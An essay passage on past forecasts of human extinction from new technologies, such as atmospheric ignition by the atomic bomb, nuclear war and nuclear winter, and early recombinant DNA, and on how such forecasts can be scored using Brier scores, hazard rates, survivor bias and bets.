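# Past forecasts of human extinction from new technologies, and how they fared

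## What a forecast of extinction claims, and how it can be scored

An extinction forecast is a claim that a named cause may kill all humans within a stated or implied time. Since the 1940s, scientists, engineers and philosophers have made such forecasts, first about the atomic bomb, then about genetic engineering, and later about machines that would build things molecule by molecule and about artificial intelligence. Some forecasters gave dates or probabilities, and several were leaders in their fields.

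The starkest forecast is attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and an architect of early American nuclear strategy. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, repeats a report that von Neumann thought it "absolutely certain" that a nuclear war would come and that everyone would die in it. This is hearsay, and the book Bostrom cites for it appeared in 1979, twenty-two years after von Neumann's death. Even so, other well-informed people had similar fears, and humanity has so far survived.

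Humanity's survival is strong evidence against a forecaster who was certain of extinction, but weak evidence against one who put the chance at 30%. If nobody built the dangerous machine, survival is no evidence of what it would have done. Forecasts therefore have to be judged individually. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) gives a current version of the argument that past forecasts were wrong. It reviews a century of expected catastrophes (bombing, fallout, overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter) and finds that the demand for them far exceeds the supply. Landau-Taylor grants that each prediction should be judged on its own merits, but many people who repeat the argument skip that step.

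### Arrival, date and harm

Extinction means that every human being is dead. An existential catastrophe, as Bostrom defines it, includes extinction and also any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world government that permanently stopped all progress would count even if nobody died, but a world war with conventional weapons would not, because humanity could recover. The claim that humans would be extinct by 2000 is easy to refute, because people are still alive. The claim that humanity would have lost its potential by 2000 is much harder to refute, because some of the losses Bostrom describes would unfold slowly.

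A forecast of harm from a new technology makes at least two claims, and either can be wrong on its own. The first is that the technology will exist, usually by a given date. The second is that it will cause the predicted harm once it exists.

A forecast of extinction from a new technology makes separate claims about whether the technology will arrive, when it will arrive, and how much harm it will do. In an invented example, an engineer warns in 1960 that by 1980 some laboratory will make a catalyst that sets seawater alight, and that the fire will kill everyone. If chemists make the catalyst in 1975 and the flame goes out within a metre, the engineer was right about arrival and date but wrong about harm. If they make it in 2015 and a spill burns off an entire inland sea before anyone can stop it, the date was 35 years out, but the fear of harm looks uncomfortably sound, although nearly everyone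 lived. If the catalyst is chemically impossible, the claim about arrival fails and the claim about harm remains untested. Humanity survives in all three cases, so its survival alone doesn't show which claims were right.

A real case of the same kind is Stanley Baldwin's forecast of the next war, which was right about the technology and its use but badly overestimated the result. In a British parliamentary debate that Landau-Taylor dates to 1932, the former prime minister predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. War came within the decade, and it included the bombing of cities. Landau-Taylor estimates that Europe lost around 7% of its people, about the same share as in the Thirty Years' War. New weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the war's deaths.

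The split also matters for forecasts with numbers, because the chance of extinction is the chance that the technology arrives multiplied by the chance of extinction if it does. Suppose Anna gives a technology a 90% chance of arriving by some date and a one-in-three chance of killing everyone by then if it arrives. Ben gives it a one-in-three chance of arriving by then and a 90% chance of killing everyone if it does. Both put extinction at 30%, so if humanity survives, a score based only on that figure rates them equally. Scoring the two parts separates them. If the technology doesn't arrive by then, Ben does better by nearly 7 to 1, because he gave that outcome a 67% chance and Anna gave it 10%. If it arrives and humanity survives, Anna does better by 18 to 1, because she gave that outcome a 60% chance and Ben gave it just over 3%.

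Dates cause a different problem because a forecaster who misses one can name a later one. The zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s in his book *The Population Bomb* (1968). According to Human Progress, an advocacy site hostile to him, he still maintained at ninety that only the dates were wrong. The site also quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter, who asked "how many years do you have to not have the world end" before you doubt the reason.

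Brand's question has a numerical answer if the forecaster states a hazard rate, the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a steady 10% a year, the chance of thirty years without the event is only 4%, so thirty such years would nearly refute the forecast. At a steady 1% a year, the chance is 74%. Landau-Taylor observes that the public loses interest in a predicted apocalypse after twenty or thirty years, which is much too soon to dismiss a 1% forecast. The median answer at a 2008 conference in Oxford was a 19% chance of extinction before 2100. Spread evenly, that is roughly 0.2% a year, and anyone who held that view would have been 96% confident that humanity would still be alive in 2026.

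### What one survival is worth

A probability here is a degree of belief, given what the forecaster knew. Bostrom uses the word this way, so an outcome can be a real risk for people who cannot yet rule it out, even if physics later shows it could never have happened.

The usual test of such probabilities is calibration, or how closely they match how often the events happen. About 30% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 30% likely should happen. This test needs many forecasts with known outcomes, which nobody can collect for human extinction. A single forecast can still receive a Brier score, and lower scores are better. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

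| Stated chance of extinction | Implied chance of survival | Brier score if people survive | Brier score if they die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

Two forecasts of extinction can be compared by dividing the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. If one forecaster gave extinction a 30% chance and another gave it 1%, survival favours the second by 0.99/0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. Someone who began undecided between them should now favour the second by 59 to 41, which hardly refutes the first. If the first had said 99%, survival would favour the second by 99 to 1. If von Neumann's reported certainty is read as having a deadline, survival past that deadline would refute it completely.

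Evidence from failed forecasts can add up. If ten independent forecasts each gave a 30% chance of extinction and humanity survived every time, the record favours a rival who gave 1% each time by about 32 to 1, because each survival favours the rival by about 1.4 to 1 and these ratios multiply. This result depends heavily on the forecasts being independent. Ten people who repeat one worry about one weapon have made something close to a single forecast, and ten forecasts that amount to three separate ones yield less than 3 to 1.

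Real forecasts overlap a good deal, so a long list of forecasters whose predictions failed contains fewer separate tests than names. According to Landau-Taylor, Ehrlich was later a chief organiser of the campaign that spread the theory of nuclear winter. Bostrom's survey of dangers cites the philosopher John Leslie, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the engineer Eric Drexler, each of whom had already published warnings.

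It is also unclear what belongs on the list. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are all too unlike human extinction from AI to supply a base rate for it. By the same reasoning, if no past class of events is similar enough to support a high probability, then past false alarms about famine or fallout are a poor basis for a very low one.

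### Survivor bias

This arithmetic treats survival as an ordinary observation. Some philosophers deny that it is one, because an extinction would leave no one to observe it. Only people in worlds without an extinction can check extinction forecasts, and the distortion this may cause is called survivor bias.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, modelled a version of the problem for natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In their simplest model, P is the chance that a catastrophe strikes in some stretch of the past, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. By Bayes's rule, the chance that surviving observers find a catastrophe in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). Suppose P is one half, Q is one tenth, and there are 200 planets. The catastrophe strikes 100 of them, and observers survive on 10 of those. Observers also survive on the 100 planets that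 were not struck, so only 10 of the 110 planets with observers, or one in eleven, have a catastrophe on record. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. As Q falls towards zero, this ratio grows without limit, and for events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

The original argument was about asteroids and volcanoes. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explicitly extends it to judging doomsday forecasters, on the grounds that people can only ever notice that such forecasters were wrong, so "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job".

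In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the effect disappears once one counts all the evidence. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after a long run of generations that each faced a possible supereruption, and Jill, who lives safely on Mars and knows Earth's history as well as Jack does. Jill would have survived to see life on Earth end, so she should take Earth's long survival as a sign that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack's evidence differs from hers only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on volcanoes. Jack should therefore draw the same conclusion, even though he could not have lived to see a different outcome.

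Thomas accepts the calculation that gives the factor of 5.5 but says that it leaves out half the evidence. Suppose Jack's ancestors lived through ten periods, one of which had an eruption, and that nine in ten eruptions kill everyone. Jack compares a high eruption rate of one in two per period with a low rate of one in eleven.

- Survival through all ten periods has a chance of about 0.25% at the high rate and 43% at the low one. That favours the low rate by about 168 to 1.
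- Given survival, finding one eruption in the record is likelier at the high rate, by about 4.3 to 1. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
- Together they favour the low rate by about 39 to 1, exactly the figure for a coin that landed heads once in ten throws.

In the comments under the essay on failed apocalypses, a reader reached the same result using an example with a coin and a painted tile. Another reader objected that the cases differ, because a person can see a tile of either colour but can never observe being dead. The first reader agreed that they differ but asked why that should change the calculation, and nobody in the exchange gave an answer.

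Thomas's case depends on a choice that philosophers dispute. When a chance event decides how many people will ever live, learning which person one is can change the odds one should give to its outcomes. A rule of trusting known chances then cannot hold both before and after one learns this. Thomas keeps the rule for people who know who they are, and is not much concerned with whether it holds for people who have no idea. Anyone who chose differently would have to analyse even Jill's position differently. Bostrom's form of the argument requires so many Earth-like planets that some were bound to produce observers. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier critique that also rejects any correction for the effect, is labelled "extremely uncertain".

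Thomas seems to have the better argument, but the dispute makes little difference to scoring a moderate forecast. Survival favours the 1% forecaster over the 30% one by 1.4 to 1 if it is ordinary evidence, and favours neither if the shadow is total. The dispute matters more for extreme forecasts and long lists, where the ratio is 99 to 1 or 32 to 1 if survival is ordinary evidence, but still even if the shadow is total. Even then, the shadow covers only events that leave no observers. Most things that could kill everyone could also kill a hundred million people, and survivors would remember that. A record with few disasters of that size is therefore evidence on either view.

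### Bets, and claims that can fail in public

Survivorship distorts the rewards for forecasting extinction, whatever it does to the evidence. The Brier score, where lower is better, normally encourages honesty because it averages over both outcomes. If the real chance of an event is 30%, a person who says 30% will average 0.21 and a person who says zero will average 0.30. But people can score an extinction forecast only if extinction hasn't happened, so a forecast of zero always gets the best score.

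Betting has the same problem. Bostrom mentions market odds as one way to pin down a best estimate, but adds in a footnote that "only a fool would bet on human extinction", since the winner could not collect. The economist Bryan Caplan partly solved this by having the optimist pay first. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan gave the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second bet, with Greg Colburn, for $250 against $500 with the same deadline.

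These bets are loans that extinction would cancel, so the terms a borrower will accept depend on both the chance they give extinction and the interest rate they could get elsewhere. Doubling in thirteen years is about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who could borrow elsewhere at 5% would accept the first bet if they put the chance of extinction at only about 6%. For a loan that doubles in under four years, the same borrower would need to put it at roughly 40%. Even that assumes the pessimist spends the money in the meantime, since one who sets the repayment aside gains little. Caplan remarks that no believer in AI doom has ever claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years. He has a point, but few lenders would make large unsecured loans on such terms.

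Forecasting tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions for points or prizes, are also poorly suited to extinction forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), describes one substitute, "intersubjective accuracy", which measures how well forecasters predict each other's answers. Forecasters can score well on this measure even when the answers they predict are wrong.

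Dated claims about intermediate steps avoid most of these problems. People will be around to see whether "a laboratory will build the first working machine by 2010" or "an accident with it will kill a thousand people by 2020" comes true. Bets on such claims can be settled, and a forecaster who makes a few dozen of them builds a track record that can be checked for calibration. A failed claim also shows which part of the argument was wrong. But these claims don't test the final step, from the technology to extinction. A forecaster may be right about every machine and every date and still be wrong that the machines will kill everyone, as Baldwin was about the bomber.

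### Warnings that people heed

A forecast can also fail because people believe the warning and remove the danger, in which case the warning will later look like a false alarm.

Some of the fears that Landau-Taylor lists as having come to nothing may have prompted the action that averted them. City smog has cleared, acid rain has gone, and manufacturers have replaced the chemicals that were depleting the ozone layer. Landau-Taylor takes this as proof that the normal operation of industry could handle the problem, but also notes that most wealthy countries mandated the clean-up of industrial waste during the 1970s. Such laws are part of how societies respond to alarm, so the improvements don't refute a forecast of what would have happened without them.

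The remedy is to read such forecasts as conditional. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 30% if nobody acts and 3% if people do, and people act. Given that action, the forecaster expected survival with 97% probability. A rival who put the chance of extinction at 1% expected it with 99% probability, so survival favors the rival's forecast by a ratio of only 1.02 to 1.

This reasoning can also excuse any failed forecast, so it needs evidence. The forecaster should have stated the condition beforehand. Somebody should have taken a particular step because of the warning, and there should be signs that the danger was growing until they did. If plant breeders would have raised harvests without the warning, then a prediction of famine was wrong about where the world was heading.

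*We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* discusses two averted disasters without drawing this distinction. Better crops and falling birth rates averted the mass famines that followers of Malthus expected, and one person's willingness to defy orders probably averted a nuclear war. Neither example shows that a public warning prevented the disaster. The nuclear case is still relevant to the forecasts, because if peace depended on one person's disobedience, the risk of war in those years was higher than the absence of a war would suggest.

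## The atomic bomb: a burning atmosphere and war within ten years

The atomic bomb inspired two very different forecasts of catastrophe. In 1942, physicists designing the bomb feared that a single explosion might set fire to the air and kill everyone. After 1945, scientists warned that governments would use the bomb in war, and in 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow predicted that this would happen within ten years. Calculation and experiment could settle only the first forecast.

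### Whether air can burn

An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Fusion, which powers stars, joins light nuclei and requires enormous heat. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the physicist Edward Teller warned at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley that the heat of a fission bomb might start fusion in nitrogen, which makes up nearly four-fifths of the air.

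Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast. The most energetic outcome is a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, which fly apart with up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. These fragments heat the surrounding air, which can set off more fusions. But fast nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The burning can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than radiation carries it away.

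Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret Los Alamos report (LA-602). They finished it in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first bomb test, though physicists had made rougher estimates before the test. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic case, they assumed that nuclei fused whenever they met, even at speeds too low to overcome their repulsion, that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV, and that all of that energy stayed where it was produced.

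They expressed the result as a safety factor, the energy lost divided by the energy gained. The fire goes out as long as this factor is above one. It stayed above one at every temperature, but the three found it disquieting that the factor fell as the air got hotter, to only about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV (about 116 billion degrees), in a passage quoted in Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*. Bethe (1946), who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, put the temperature of the air or water around a real bomb at about one million degrees.

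Konopinski and colleagues added that only a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres could heat enough air to such a temperature. Even then, hot electrons would lose extra energy to the light passing through the fireball. The three therefore concluded in the report's summary that a chain reaction in air was impossible. They were more guarded on the last page, where they called it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread but added that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause catastrophic radioactive contamination worldwide.

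### Three in a million

Many accounts say that the physicists put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 article in a Sunday newspaper supplement, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton, head of the project's Chicago laboratory. They had discussed a meeting at a lake in Michigan, where Robert Oppenheimer, who was to direct Los Alamos, told Compton of Teller's fear. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and calculation then "proved the figures slightly less".

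Three in a million was the most risk that Compton would accept, and the calculated risk is described only as slightly lower. Even this much is doubtful. Many of Compton's words in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost exactly, and Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, wonders how much of the interview took place. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, in an interview printed in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The number has also changed in retelling, and Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

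LA-602 contains no such probability. Its safety factor of 1.6 compares two rates of energy flow and doesn't measure odds. Compton may well have named a limit of that size, because he took the danger seriously. In a filmed interview for the archive Web of Stories, Teller recalled that Compton treated the danger as one of the main arguments for building a separate laboratory. But nobody has produced a calculation that yields the figure.

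When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived Buck's number in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Bethe was right about the air, but in 1942 the physicists had no measurements of nitrogen fusion and could not rule ignition out. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, writes in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that Enrico Fermi, the project's leading experimenter, did not accept Bethe's assurance. By the Trinity test, ignition had become a joke, and Fermi was offering bets on it. But the flash was so long and bright that James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

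### When the calculation may be wrong

Three Leicester undergraduates, Fotedar, Owusu-Boamah and McCrea (2024), have since calculated the kind of figure missing from Buck's story. *Atmospheric Ignition* puts the chance that Trinity would start a chain reaction at 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁹, or about one in eight billion billion. A single calculation does not justify that much confidence, because calculations contain mistakes much more often than that.

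Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A risk report gives only the chance of X if A is true. The chance that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The case where the argument is sound then contributes just under one in a billion to the risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Replacing one in a billion with the Leicester students' number still gives about one in a million, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility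 of error. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same criticism of a physicist who, in a talk on the dangers of high-energy experiments, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

One in a thousand is a moderate estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of medical publishing in which journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal faced the scrutiny that the leading ones do. They also describe an error in a real safety case. A particle collider at Brookhaven had run for five years when two critics pointed out that its safety argument, which took the Earth's survival as evidence, ignored survivor bias. The corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year.

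Errors can also make a risk look too large, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall only slightly, while it can rise a great deal. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be flawed, but calculate that even a 90% chance that they are wrong would leave the risk in their example at about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The formula's weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Retraction rates don't measure this chance, and Ord and colleagues admit that it is the hardest part to estimate. If a flawed argument left only a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the total in the example would be two in a billion, barely above the report's own figure. The formula gives good reason to doubt absurdly small risk estimates, but it can't show that a danger is real.

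### The test that went wrong

American weapon designers made a serious error of this kind at the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They were testing a hydrogen bomb, in which fission sets off fusion, and it yielded 15 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the predicted yield as five to six megatons. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site, gives the prediction as a best guess of six and a range of four to eight.

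The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers counted on the lighter kind, lithium-6, to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They expected little from lithium-7, which made up about 60% of the lithium, but it produced tritium too. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the underlying physics but left out an important reaction.

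Bravo showed that able physicists with every reason to be careful could overlook a nuclear reaction. Its yield was 2.5 times the best guess, and an error of that size in the wrong direction would have more than used up the safety factor of 1.6 in LA-602. The comparison is limited, though, because the factor was 1.6 only at temperatures about a hundred thousand times higher than those around a bomb. Bravo's designers had also tried to predict the most likely yield, whereas Konopinski and colleagues had assumed the worst wherever they were unsure.

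Wiescher and Langanke point out that Konopinski and colleagues also overlooked a reaction in LA-602. Neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. Weapons tests roughly doubled the amount of carbon-14 in the air by the 1960s, but this reaction did not help the air burn.

### How physicists closed the question

Ord and colleagues recommend several independent arguments, so that one still holds if another fails. The case against ignition now has at least four.

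- Bethe compared the bomb with stars. Hydrogen reacts with carbon and nitrogen at the centre of a star, which is about twenty times hotter than the surroundings of a bomb, and there the reaction takes millions of years. Stars stay hot because radiation takes so long to escape from them, while a small pocket of hot air or water cools almost at once.
- Alexander Zucker and others at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured nitrogen fusion in the 1950s, on an accelerator built for the purpose. It was less likely than LA-602 had assumed. Nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the data.
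- The Livermore weapons laboratory recalculated the problem after Dudley's article. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, describes a simulated explosion of 375 megatons with reaction rates set far above the measured ones. The burning stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion.
- Batzel also considered what would happen if the radiation could not escape. Burning all the nitrogen in a volume of air would then heat it to less than 1.5 thousandths of an MeV, because over 99% of the energy would go into radiation. Nitrogen nuclei need about 8.6 MeV to get close enough to fuse.

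The last argument is the most reassuring because it hardly depends on how readily nitrogen fuses. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Livermore published the general result in 1979, in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*. They concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear explosion "under any circumstances". The Soviet Union had already set off a 50-megaton bomb in 1961 without igniting the air.

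The forecast was therefore right that the bomb would be built, but wrong that it would ignite the atmosphere. The Trinity test by itself is almost no evidence against a three-in-a-million risk of ignition. Knowledge of the mechanism refutes the forecast. Few forecasts of extinction have been refuted so completely. This one was because it concerned a single physical process that people could measure in parts without trying to ignite the atmosphere.

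### Szilard's cobalt and Snow's deadline

Bethe ended the 1946 article by calling nuclear war an "immeasurably greater danger" than a burning ocean. That danger grew with the hydrogen bomb. On 26 February 1950, in a Chicago radio discussion, the physicist Leo Szilard explained how such a bomb could kill everyone. Its makers would surround it with a material that the explosion would turn into long-lived radioactive dust, which would settle over the whole Earth. Szilard estimated that about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would be enough. People came to call the device a cobalt bomb, because cobalt suits the purpose. Its radioactive form takes about five years to lose half its strength.

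Szilard described what the technology would make possible, but did not estimate how likely anyone was to do it. The United States tested the first hydrogen bomb in 1952. No government has admitted to building the doomsday version, so his claim about the harm it would cause remains untested.

Snow made a much more specific forecast in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a speech to American scientists in New York in December 1960. He said the United States and the Soviet Union could either accept restrictions on nuclear weapons, at limited risk, or continue the arms race. If they continued, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and some of the bombs would go off "within, at the most, ten years". Snow called this a certainty and said he was speaking as responsibly as he could. He reasoned statistically that if enough states made enough bombs, accident, folly or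 madness would sooner or later set some of them off.

Snow predicted explosions and disaster but did not say that everyone would die, although his claim is often retold as a prophecy of doom. He was right about China, which tested its first bomb in October 1964, but most of the other states he expected to follow it did not. There was no nuclear attack or accidental nuclear explosion in the ten years. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs did crash in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and in both cases the ordinary explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

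In 1963 the two powers and Britain agreed to stop testing in the air, in space and under water. This is a reason to say that Snow's condition was not met, but a weak one, because testing continued underground and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. Snow had said that an arms race of roughly this kind made disaster certain, and a forecast of certainty that fails gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

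Snow's statistical reasoning still holds if the yearly risk is lower than his forecast implied. For an explosion to be 99% likely within ten years, the chance would have to be about 37% a year. *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, an online article, reports estimates of the chance of nuclear war in the coming year that range from one in a million to 7%. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting group, gave 0.7%. The table shows how likely the peace would have been to last if each rate had stayed constant since Snow spoke.

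| Chance of nuclear war per year | No war by the end of 1970 | No war by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7% | 93% | 63% |
| 7% | 48% | 0.8% |
| 37% | 1% | practically zero |

Sixty-six years without nuclear war rule out Snow's rate and are strong evidence against a steady rate of 7% a year. But such a long run without war is only 1.6 times as likely at a rate of one in a million a year as at 0.7% a year. The real rate must also have varied, and was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in most years since.

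### Nuclear winter and the claim of extinction

Until 1983, most warnings that a nuclear war could kill everyone were based on radiation. That December, *Science* published two papers that gave a different reason. In *Nuclear Winter*, Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, and that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25°C after a war of several thousand megatons. They modeled a single column of air and left out winds and the warmth of the oceans.

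The statement about extinction is in the companion paper, *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War*, whose first author was Paul Ehrlich. It says that "extinction of the human species itself cannot be excluded". This claim is cautious but nearly impossible to score, because people could agree with it whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a million or one in two.

Better climate models soon weakened the claim. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, using a model with winds and oceans, found much milder cooling. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986) they wrote that the original apocalyptic conclusions now had "a vanishingly low level of probability". In 2007 Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov repeated the calculation with a modern model and found that the cold would last much longer than people had thought. If 150 million tons of soot reached the upper atmosphere,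 the world would cool by 7 to 8°C on average and still be about 4°C cooler after ten years.

Recent studies have focused on food. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly by starvation. In 2025, Yuning Shi and colleagues modelled the maize harvest and found losses from 7% after a small regional war to 80% after a global one. People would still survive in these scenarios, especially in the southern hemisphere. In 2012, Oman put the chance that the 150-million-ton case would leave nobody alive at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey also thought nuclear war much less likely to kill everyone than to kill a billion people.

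The flawed-calculation argument applies to Oman's estimate too. The estimate is small enough for an error in the models to matter, and the models leave out much of what would follow such a war, including disease and the collapse of trade. The models could also overstate the danger. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Other climate scientists dispute how the simulation represented the burning cities. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the subject in 2025 and found large uncertainties at every step, starting with how much would burn and how high the smoke would go.

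Confident estimates of how many people a nuclear war could kill have differed widely. In an article on the website of the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, Ellsberg recalls asking Teller in 1982, who said the weapons could not possibly kill more than a quarter of humanity. Ellsberg himself estimates, according to *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, that 98% of people would starve if they did not die of something else first. Xia and colleagues estimate that well over half of humanity would die, which makes Teller's limit look much too low. But even Ellsberg's figure would leave about 160 million survivors from today's population. Extinction now looks unlikely even in a full-scale nuclear war, though only a war could test that.

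### Whether survival was luck

The long peace might reflect a low risk, or a high risk and good luck. The best evidence for luck is the record of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov reportedly refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo from a submarine that American ships were harassing. In September 1983, another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false. Joseph Cirincione, in a summary printed in the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), adds a case from 1995, when Russian officers mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for an American attack and recommended a launch, but President Boris Yeltsin overruled them.

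Even if both are at peace, a country that has had ten false alarms has more to worry about than one that has had none. Survivorship bias matters little here, because a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors to record it.

The reply is that each near miss is also a case in which somebody or something prevented a war. Even if Petrov had believed the attack was real, his superiors might have doubted it because it involved only five missiles. If each alarm had an even chance of leading to war, ten would pass safely only about once in a thousand times. If each had a 5% chance, all ten would pass safely about 60% of the time. A long list of alarms without a war is therefore good evidence that alarms seldom lead to one.

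The reply reduces the estimated danger but does not eliminate it. If there were ten alarms in 66 years, each with a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war, the risk would be about 0.8% a year, close to the Good Judgment Project's estimate. The number of alarms is an assumption, since nobody has a complete list and governments keep many of the records secret. At that rate, the chance of avoiding nuclear war during Snow's ten years would have been more than 90%, and a child born today who lived to eighty would have a 46% chance of seeing one.

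## Genetic engineering: the 1974 moratorium and the bet on a million casualties

Biologists raised the alarm about genetic engineering after they had made it work. In 1973, researchers in California reported that they could join pieces of DNA from different sources and put the result into a bacterium, which copied it every time it divided. Biologists call such combined DNA recombinant DNA. The dispute that followed was therefore only about how much harm the technology would do.

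The bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli*, which laboratories had used for decades. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* suggests that it was the best-understood species in the world. But some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A dangerous gene might therefore pass from a laboratory culture to a technician's gut, and from there to the rest of the world.

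### What Berg's committee asked for

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, but he shelved the plan after other scientists objected. Two years later, according to Time magazine's 1977 report *Doomsday*, other laboratories were requesting materials for the same type of experiment, and Berg said he was "really shocked".

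In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories asked only for careful thought before anyone put other animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

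Berg and the other signatories wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The worst outcome they named was a possible increase in cancer or other diseases, and they did not mention extinction. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the moratorium, and describes it as the first voluntary one in the history of science.

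### Asilomar and the American rules

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the moratorium. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most of the work should go ahead, with safeguards matched to the estimated risk of each experiment.

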